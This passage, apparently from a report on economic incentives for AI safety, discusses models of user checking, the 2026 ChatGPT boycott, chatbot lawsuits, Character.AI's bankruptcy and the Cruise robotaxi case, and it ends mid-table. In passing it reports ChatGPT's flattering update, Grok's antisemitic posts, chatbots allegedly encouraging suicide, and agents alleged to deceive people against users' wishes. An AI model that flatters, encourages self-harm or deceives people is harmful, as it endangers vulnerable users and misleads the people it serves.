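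When every developer is safe, the user who always adopts earns 4 and the reader earns 3.1. The reader earns less because getting the information takes 0.5 off the payoff and the outlet's mistakes lead the reader to miss one safe product in ten. Reading is the best choice only while fewer than about 88% of developers are safe. Above that level, users gradually switch to adopting everything. Once the share of readers drops below 31%, developers can save money by skimping on safety, and unsafe products return.

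Reading also stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, because so little is then worth adopting that users do better to adopt nothing. With no customers to win, developers save money by being unsafe, so the market does not restore safety.

In many of the simulations, the careful outlet gained readers, developers became safe, users started to adopt blindly, unsafe developers exploited them, and the cycle began again. In others, the population collapsed, with all developers unsafe and nobody adopting anything. When safety cost twice as much as above, a population that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% led to collapse.

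Their simulations of smaller populations, with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried something new at random, were more encouraging. Even when every developer was unsafe and every user refused to adopt at first, the populations repeatedly escaped this state and reached high levels of safety and adoption. A few people willing to experiment may be enough to restart a market that has lost its users' trust.

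The outlets in this model investigate regardless of whether it pays them. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, gave commentators interests of their own. A commentator whose advice users follow gains b_I from a correct recommendation and loses c_w from a wrong one. Investigating costs c_I and guarantees a correct answer, while guessing goes wrong with probability p_w. Investigation pays when

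p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

Balabanova and colleagues keep p_w fixed, but in a market where nearly every developer was careful, a commentator could call them all safe and seldom be wrong. Outlets might then stop investigating while readers also lost interest, and the few careless developers would have little to fear from either.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also limit their model to harms that fall on the user, such as bad medical advice or leaked conversations. Users in the model avoid an unsafe product to protect themselves, so it gives no reason to expect them to give up a product that serves them well but endangers someone else.

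### What repeated use adds

People usually use the same AI system many times, and can sometimes check how it behaves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user who deals with the same developer for r rounds. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others adopt it at first, spend a little time or money checking what the developer did, and stop using the product if it was unsafe. An unsafe developer gets only one round of business from such a user instead of r. The model also includes a penalty v, such as a fine, that an unsafe developer pays when users adopt its product.

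The payoffs give another threshold. If c is the cost of safety, and every user either checks or always adopts, safety pays when the share of users who check exceeds

(c − v) / ((b_c − v)(1 − 1/r)).

In most of the simulations b_c = 4, c = 0.5, v = 0.1 and r = 10, which makes the share about 11%. This is well below the 31% in the media model, mainly because safety costs less here. If it cost 1 and there were no penalty, the share would be 28%. A longer relationship helps at first, because an unsafe developer loses more future business, but going from ten rounds to a hundred makes little difference.

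Repeated use helps more by letting users check less often. In one strategy, users check every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, they check 4.75 times on average instead of ten. Even occasional checking takes some effort, so once most developers are safe, users are tempted to stop checking altogether.

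Bashir and colleagues simulated this starting from an even mix of strategies. When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe. When each check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a user gained from a safe product, the share of safe developers rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and most users gave up on the technology. When users and developers instead learned from their own trial and error, safe development persisted at higher costs, because some users kept checking after most had stopped.

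Three long-run outcomes were stable: developers were unsafe and users stayed away, developers were unsafe and users adopted anyway, or developers were safe and users adopted. Unsafe products stayed popular when they still gave users some benefit and the penalty for being unsafe was smaller than the cost of safety. Universal safety and adoption were stable only when the penalty exceeded that cost. Without such a penalty, occasional checking could keep many developers safe, but it could not keep all of them safe permanently.

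Developers in this model are either always safe or always unsafe, but a real developer could be tempted to act safely until its users checked less often and then become unsafe. Users who checked a quarter of the time would need four rounds on average to notice, and the developer might do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, users showed how fast they can react. On February 27, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that would in effect replace Anthropic's models with ChatGPT in classified systems, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The US government had just shut out Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT and claimed 4 million participants on its website, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026).

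*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On the Saturday after the deal was announced, nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before (a 295% increase). Over the four days to March 3, daily deletions averaged three times the previous month's level. US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and passed 5,000 on Monday.

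Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had ranked 124th in the US App Store a month earlier. It reached first place that Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Income from its in-app subscriptions rose 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday.

Despite these figures, ChatGPT seems to have lost only a small share of its users. Lee reports how much uninstalls rose but not how many there were, and even after a fourfold increase they could be few compared with the total number of users. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week's level. Its daily users worldwide rose by 3% on Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also sixty times the size of Claude's, so if Claude had doubled its audience by drawing only on ChatGPT's users, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of them.

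Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor who studies the AI assistant market, thought the dispute had drawn new people to chatbots. In April he said in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the boycott, while Anthropic's "went way up".

OpenAI still reacted quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company should not have rushed the deal and announced plans to amend the contract to bar domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. So a developer may respond to bad publicity before it loses many customers, perhaps because it fears more will leave or because the criticism embarrasses its leaders and staff.

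But users were boycotting over a military contract, not an accident. The decision was public, nobody doubted who had made it, and Claude was an obvious alternative from a company that had taken a different position. In the media model's terms, q was close to 1. Users who hear about an AI accident usually have much less information, so the boycott probably shows how fast users can punish a developer under favourable conditions.

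### Did the shift last?

By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world's AI assistant users, compared with 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, Pearl reported. These shares seem inconsistent with the sixty-to-one ratio in March, so they probably measure something broader than mobile apps. ChatGPT's share first dropped below 50% in March, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, which fits the timing of the boycott. But ChatGPT still had 62% more monthly users than a year before, and its share fell because rivals grew faster. It had also started showing advertisements that year, which gave users another reason to try other assistants.

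Claude kept gaining paying customers, though estimates of the growth vary widely. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) put it at 75% between January and late June, while Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, reported that the number of paying customers tripled between January and April. Much of this growth may have been unrelated to the boycott. The New Consumer (2026) dated the upturn in spending on Claude to around the end of 2025, two months before the Pentagon deal. Anthropic also released a better model, Claude 4.6, in February, and added a feature that let people import their saved memories from rival chatbots.

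Most people who were already paying for ChatGPT stayed. In YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, an analysis of emailed receipts, 80.4% of those who paid only for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 were still paying for it six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. About a quarter of the people who had paid for both ended up paying only for Claude, and 5% only for ChatGPT. YipitData may have missed some cancellations, and its figures do not show why people left. But they suggest that people were more likely to leave if they already had an alternative they knew and liked.

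### When the chatbot itself caused harm

Users have sometimes made a developer withdraw a badly behaved model. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. Many users complained that they could no longer use it, and OpenAI reversed the change after a week, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. This is close to what Klein and Leffler described, because users could see the fault for themselves and disliked it.

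A few months later, users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update, with GPT-5. The new model made fewer factual errors, according to the company's own demonstrations, but many users had become attached to GPT-4o and missed its manner. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Altman later promised a new version with more of the personality that people had liked. Customers can reward a developer for whatever pleases them, including a manner that may be bad for them.

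Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more severe case. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X, and around the end of the year people used it to make sexualized images of women without their consent. Good data on how many users left because of either episode are hard to find, but Kitson reports card payments up to April 2026 that allow a rough comparison with Anthropic, which had no comparable scandal. At both companies, about 65% of new paying customers were still subscribers after one month, 50% after three and 40% after six. These figures give no sign that Grok's subscribers were unusually quick to leave, though they average over customers who joined at different times, so they could hide a brief rise in cancellations, and they don't count people who never signed up because of the scandals.

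The image scandal also shows why users may never start a boycott, since the people who asked for the images got what they wanted. This corresponds to the stable outcome in Bashir and colleagues' model where an unsafe product stays popular because it still benefits its users. Reputation can then restrain the developer only if users care about harm to strangers, or if advertisers, staff or governments step in.

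### How easily customers can leave

Consumers can easily switch chatbots. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and found that only 20% to 45% of paying customers stayed with the same company for a year. Many left for a better product. According to Kitson, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the share of its rival's customers who started paying the releasing company rose by about 25%. A company that loses customers over a scandal may therefore make up the loss within a month if it has a strong new model.

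Low loyalty has mixed effects on the incentive to be safe. Customers who can leave easily can threaten to do so more credibly, but a customer who would probably leave soon anyway is worth less to keep. The invented company saves $30 per subscriber by skipping safety work. If only 45% of its customers stay each year, it needs a yearly profit of about $43 from each of them to make safety pay, up from $3, even if all of them would notice. At a retention rate of 20%, it needs $135. This calculation covers only existing customers. If newcomers also remember the failure and stay away, high turnover no longer protects the company, because it loses their business too.

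Price competition weakens the incentive further. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes, which the researchers expect will limit what the companies can charge. Klein and Leffler argue that a seller behaves well to protect its profit on future sales. If competition drives that profit towards zero, a developer loses little when a customer leaves, unless users will pay extra for safety.

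Egan and colleagues' data leave out people who use free versions and companies that buy AI for their staff. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, adds that card records cannot show why a customer chose a service. The records do show that only 2.9% of US consumers paid for any of the four companies' services in April 2026. OpenAI lost no subscription income from the free users who joined the boycott, but it did lose some advertising income and some future subscribers.

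How much a consumer boycott hurts a company also depends on how much of its revenue comes from consumers. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but only about 20% of Anthropic's. If each company lost a tenth of its consumer subscription income, OpenAI would lose about 6% of its revenue and Anthropic about 2%. Anthropic depends much more on what businesses think of it.

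Business customers can judge an AI system better before they buy than consumers can. They can test it on their own work, ask about security, and write conditions into a contract. They also have more at stake, since a chatbot's mistakes can damage their own reputation. However, Fideres, an economic consultancy, warns that switching becomes more expensive as businesses build workflows and AI agents around a single model. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that business software companies in general kept a median of 91% of their existing customers' revenue in 2025, though this is not directly comparable with the figures for consumer chatbots.

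A business that has built its systems around a developer's model may put up with an accident that would make a consumer leave the same day. Business customers have the most influence before they sign, when the developer could gain or lose years of income at once. A developer that wants such contracts has good reason to avoid a public failure while customers are still choosing, and less reason once they are locked in.

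## Losing money: investors and courts

A developer that keeps its customers after a failure may still suffer financially. Investors may sell its shares, which makes it harder for the developer to raise money and reduces the wealth of managers who own stock. Courts may order it to compensate victims. Economists have measured investors' reactions for decades in industries such as drugs, cars and air travel. Few such measurements exist for AI, and many of the largest lawsuits are still undecided.

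### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. In February 2023, for example, the press noticed that Google's new chatbot, Bard, had got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement. That day, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7%, while the US stock market fell 1.1%.

The researcher first predicts what the share would have done without the news, based on how it usually moves with the market. Suppose Alphabet's shares usually moved by 1.1% when the market moved by 1%. The predicted fall is then 1.2%. Subtracting this from the actual fall leaves 6.5%, which economists call the abnormal return. Alphabet had been worth about $1.4 trillion, so the news appears to have cost its shareholders about $90 billion. In general,

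abnormal return = R − (a + bM),

where R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and a and b come from earlier trading days. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly.

The $90 billion fall in Google's market value should not be attributed entirely to one wrong answer, because Microsoft had presented a chatbot version of its Bing search engine the day before and investors were already worried that Google was falling behind. An event study cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. It also misses losses that investors expected, because the share price already reflected them before the accident. The method cannot be used for companies without listed shares, such as Character.AI. Even a perfect estimate would measure only shareholders' losses, not the harm to anyone else.

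Share prices also move for unrelated reasons. If a share typically moves by 2% a day, nobody can detect a 1% loss after a single accident. Averaging over 100 accidents reduces the noise to 0.2%, which makes the same loss easy to detect. But the noise falls this much only if the 100 returns are independent, which matters for the studies of cyberattacks below.

### Recalls and plane crashes

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied recalls of drugs and cars. Drug company shareholders lost about 6% of their investment around the time of a recall. In both industries, the losses were much larger than the direct costs of destroying or repairing the faulty products, so investors apparently expected lawsuits and lost sales as well. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected errors in the car data and found little evidence that recalls hurt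 car manufacturers' shares.

Airline crashes cost shareholders little. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found an average loss of about 1%, or $4.5 million in 1985 prices, far below the social loss from a fatal crash. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that shares fell after crashes caused by pilot error, but not significantly after crashes for which the airline was not to blame. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation.

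This gives some support to the idea that accidents give companies a financial reason to be careful, because an airline that loses money only when it is at fault has a clear reason to train its pilots. But public investigators examine every serious plane crash, while outsiders rarely get a comparable account of what went wrong inside an AI company.

Investors' reaction also depends on who is harmed. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much in share value as they paid in legal penalties. Damage to reputation seems to have added little, probably because pollution mostly hurts neighbours rather than customers. If AI developers' products mostly harm people other than their customers, the developers may lose little beyond what courts and regulators make them pay.

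### Cyberattacks and AI incidents

Cyberattacks are a useful comparison for AI because they are also software failures that can harm customers, although the company is a victim too. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied news of incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The companies' shares lost 0.89% on average, a highly statistically significant loss.

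However, cyber incidents make share prices more volatile, and the companies they hit tend to be similar, so their shares often move together. The usual test doesn't account for either problem, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both, the average loss was no longer statistically significant. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Health companies lost 5.2% on average.

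Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 attacks on US companies over the same years and reported larger effects. The companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were greater when the attack was severe, when major outlets covered it, and when the company had not been attacked before. It is unclear how much of these average losses would remain after the corrections that Maréchal and colleagues made.

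Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found larger losses at companies with stronger data privacy systems, perhaps because investors had trusted them more. A company known for safety therefore has more to lose from a failure. That gives it a reason to stay careful, but it also makes a reputation for safety riskier to build.

Most companies can afford even a harmful cyber incident. Maréchal and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 incidents in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, about as much as a typical company spent on IT security in a year. A company that expects the median loss has little reason to spend much more on prevention.

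There is much less direct evidence on AI incidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21.04% at companies that had an AI incident, and a loss of 0.13% over three days across the rest of the financial industry. The 21.04% loss is far larger than the losses from recalls, crashes or data breaches, but it comes from only five US financial firms. With so few firms, a single collapse can dominate the average. If four firms lost 5% and one lost 85%, the average would also be 21%. Because all five were banks or other financial companies, the study is also weak evidence about investors in AI developers.

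Investors might instead punish risky companies before anything goes wrong. If they dislike a risk that they cannot avoid by spreading their investments, they will hold shares exposed to it only for a higher expected return, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for this effect using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. Shen measured daily changes in news coverage of different kinds of risk, how strongly each company's shares reacted to those changes, and whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

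Only the misinformation category had a reliable effect. Shares that did well when this coverage rose unexpectedly earned about half a percentage point more per month than shares that did badly, after adjustment for other known risks. But the peaks in coverage mostly reflected policy news, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were reacting to uncertainty about AI policy rather than to misinformation itself. The articles did not yield a usable measure for the separate category of AI safety and system failures.

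So there is no evidence here that investors charge developers in advance for the risk of accidents. They may have little reason to, because an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can absorb one company's failure, and Shen expected most technical failures to affect only particular systems. A developer's share price can still fall after an accident, but by then the developer has already decided how much to spend on safety.

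### Lawsuits over chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their son for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week to launch before a rival Google product. A court that accepted this claim would be punishing OpenAI for the kind of shortcut that developers take in race models.

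OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It argued in court that Raine had misused ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. About a week after the parents sued, the company announced parental controls, which it introduced in September 2025. It had already changed how ChatGPT answered questions about personal problems and added reminders to take breaks.

More families have sued OpenAI since. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In December 2026 it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

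Victims may find it hard to show that a chatbot's developer is legally responsible for what a user did. A woman sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attacker. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If courts widely accept such arguments, a developer may have to pay only its legal fees even after a serious accident.

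Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. The states say, for example, that the products encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also say OpenAI broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

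If the states win on these grounds, developers will have a reason to match their conduct to their promises. They could do this by testing more, but it would be cheaper to promise less.

Besides the risks of chatbot conversations, the states describe AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against the user's wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested such agents. These claims could make a developer pay for failures that resemble the larger risks researchers worry about, as well as for upsetting or misleading users.

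### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters and was popular with teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intimate attachment to Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined to treat the chatbots' words as protected speech at that stage. The parties later settled without publishing the terms.

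Character.AI responded with larger product changes than OpenAI did. It hired more safety staff, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits and public pressure thus led the company to restrict the core of its product for an important group of users.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but its accounts suggest that its safety failures were not what destroyed it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025.

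Koebler (2026) argued in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that many AI companies have similar costs, and that the largest survive because they can raise new money or use advertising income. The lawsuits may have made it harder for Character.AI to find such money. It had also lost its founders and dozens of other employees to Google in 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The available figures do not show how much each of these problems contributed to the bankruptcy.

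Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023. At the bankruptcy auction, a new investment company won the app and the AI models with a bid worth just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some of Character.AI's legal claims. The sale was not yet final in early December. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Delaware court was due to consider it on December 7 and 8, and *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that state regulators were pushing back.

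The two bids total about $52 million, which would have to cover lenders and suppliers as well as injured users. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. Buyers in such sales usually take over the business without most of its old debts, so the product can survive while victims compete for what the old company has left. In Garcia's case, Google was also a defendant, so compensation depended less on Character.AI's own assets, but most small developers have no partner of that size.

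### The Tesla verdict

A larger company can pay far more with little effect on its finances. In 2019 a Tesla in Florida drove through a T-junction with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The Tesla hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do, while Tesla blamed the driver.

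In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one third responsible for an accident. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed $243 million in total, more than five times its share of the harm. Shavell's rule is to raise damages when injurers often escape payment. The total would be about right under that rule if Tesla paid for only one in six such accidents.

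The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal. It had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, but after the verdict it settled at least two other Autopilot cases before they reached a jury. The best-known safety change came before the trial, in December 2023, when Tesla, under pressure from the US road safety regulator, recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

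Tesla's revenue in 2024 was $97.7 billion, which is more than the whole award per day on average. Its shares fell by 1.8% on the day of the verdict, but the S&P 500 index of large US companies also fell by 1.6% that day, after a weak jobs report. The verdict therefore accounts for very little of the fall in Tesla's shares.

A verdict as large as the one against Tesla, $243 million, would equal about a week's revenue for OpenAI, which reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. In the earlier example, safety tests that cost $50 million paid off only if an accident would cost the developer more than $833 million, which would take four such verdicts. But a faulty chatbot can harm many people in similar ways. If all 33 coordinated cases ended in awards of $243 million, OpenAI would owe about $8 billion, or more than 60% of its 2025 revenue. That is an extreme scenario, since some plaintiffs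 may lose and others may settle for much less. Still, developers have more reason to fear many similar cases than a single large one, unless lawmakers adopt proposals for higher damages or compulsory insurance.

### How often incidents have consequences

Famous lawsuits show little about what usually happens after an AI failure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents. A language model extracted the reported responses and sorted them into 32 types. It found at least one response in 6,902 entries, and the researchers classified nearly all of these.

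Between 33.5% and 44.6% of the classified entries involved legal or regulatory action, depending on the collection. Financial or market responses, such as compensation, settlements and removal from app stores, appeared in 12.6% to 15.8%. In 19.5% to 25.2%, someone withdrew the system or restricted its use. Legal or regulatory action followed roughly a quarter to a third of all incidents, including those with no reported response, and financial or market responses followed about a tenth.

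These shares probably overstate how often developers pay. Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet repair, and incidents that nobody noticed are missing. The legal category includes suits that have only been filed and investigations that may end without a penalty. It also includes action against people and companies other than developers. A US court fined two lawyers and their firm after the lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot made up a refund policy.

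## Losing permission: regulators, public backlash and shared blame

Lawsuits take years and even a large award may cost a developer little, but a regulator that controls a permit can stop a business in a day. This happened in October 2023 to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco. After a single accident, Cruise lost the permits California requires for carrying passengers without a driver. Its main rival, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits.

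### The Cruise accident

In August 2023 California regulators fully approved both companies' driverless taxi services in San Francisco. City officials were already annoyed with robotaxis that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked Cruise to scale back.

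*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the October 2 accident from reports that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven car in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Almost at once, the robotaxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had designed it to pull over after a collision.

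Koopman notes that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. He also suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If this guess is right, public pressure to fix a visible nuisance made a serious accident worse.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. Cruise showed city officials the full video and discussed it with them, but journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact. The DMV says Cruise did not tell it about the dragging, and that it found out later from another agency.

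Cruise also met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The part of the video that showed the dragging did not play because of technical problems, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its written report and out of a second report ten days after the accident.

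On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but within days it grounded all its driverless cars (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It then recalled 950 cars and cut its workforce by 24%. The chief executive resigned, and ten others involved in briefing regulators also left.

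Accounts differ on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. A law firm that Cruise hired found no intentional deception and blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

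Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, and less because of the crash. The case is therefore better evidence that companies are punished for hiding an accident than for causing one, although the DMV also objected to the cars themselves.

### How an accident can end a lead

Cruise's official fines were small. It paid $1.5 million to NHTSA (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*), $500,000 to settle the criminal charge, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). GM later estimated that restructuring Cruise would save more than $1 billion a year, so the fines, about $2.1 million in total, equaled less than a day of savings. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could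 not sell driverless rides in California while Waymo went on selling them.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the accident. GM might have stopped even without the accident. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. But the accident probably made both problems worse, because it set Cruise back by a year and left the market to its strongest competitor.

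Waymo's paid rides in the US rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 100,000 by the end of August, S&P Global reported. By June 2025 Waymo had passed 250,000 a week and held 27% of San Francisco's ride market (The Star, *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US*, 2025). In September 2026 its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

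Seed Daily credits Cruise's collapse with making Waymo the market leader, but the gain was not immediate. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that driverless taxis carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, more than six months after Cruise had stopped. By September 2025 the figure was nearly five million, all of it Waymo's. After Cruise failed, Waymo still had to get approval for new areas and put more cars on the road.

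Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI companies and countries should expect this kind of reversal. Being first to an advanced AI system brings benefits that build up over years, but accidents reduce them, so a later competitor with fewer accidents may end up ahead. Jackson compares the competition to a marathon, however, and runners can also be hurt by other people's carelessness. Cruise's accident, for example, caused some trouble for Waymo.

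### When blame spreads and when rivals gain

On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, San Francisco's city attorney again asked the state to reverse its unlimited expansion of all self-driving cars (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). A week later, when local leaders wanted more say over robotaxis, the mayor of Los Angeles wrote to the utilities commission. Smart Cities Dive reported that a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car in early 2024.

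Waymo had meanwhile asked to expand into Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. The commission briefly suspended the request in February, after a collision injured a cyclist and local leaders raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Waymo expansion into San Mateo, Los Angeles counties gets approved*. It approved the request on March 1, six weeks after Waymo filed it. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) mentions protests from four public bodies and a taxi drivers' group, and 81 letters of support. The commission's staff found that many of the objections concerned general policy on self-driving cars, which earlier decisions had settled. The suspension thus delayed Waymo by a few weeks at most, and Cruise was only part of the reason for it.

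A spillover is the effect of one developer's failure on the reputation, sales or regulation of the others. If the public or the government blames the whole industry, the careless developer bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose an industry has five equal firms and an accident costs them 100 in total through lost business and stricter rules. The firm that caused the accident loses 20, and the other four lose 80 between them. That firm has a financial reason to consider only its own 20 when it decides how careful to be.

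If customers and permits move to rivals, the careless developer may lose more than society does, because its rivals gain much of the profit it loses.

Both effects change the earlier example, in which a developer could spend $50 million on tests to lower the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 4%. The figures below are also invented.

| What an accident does | Loss to the careless developer | Average saving from the tests | Do the tests pay? |
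|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the careless developer alone $1 billion | $1 billion | $60 million | Yes |
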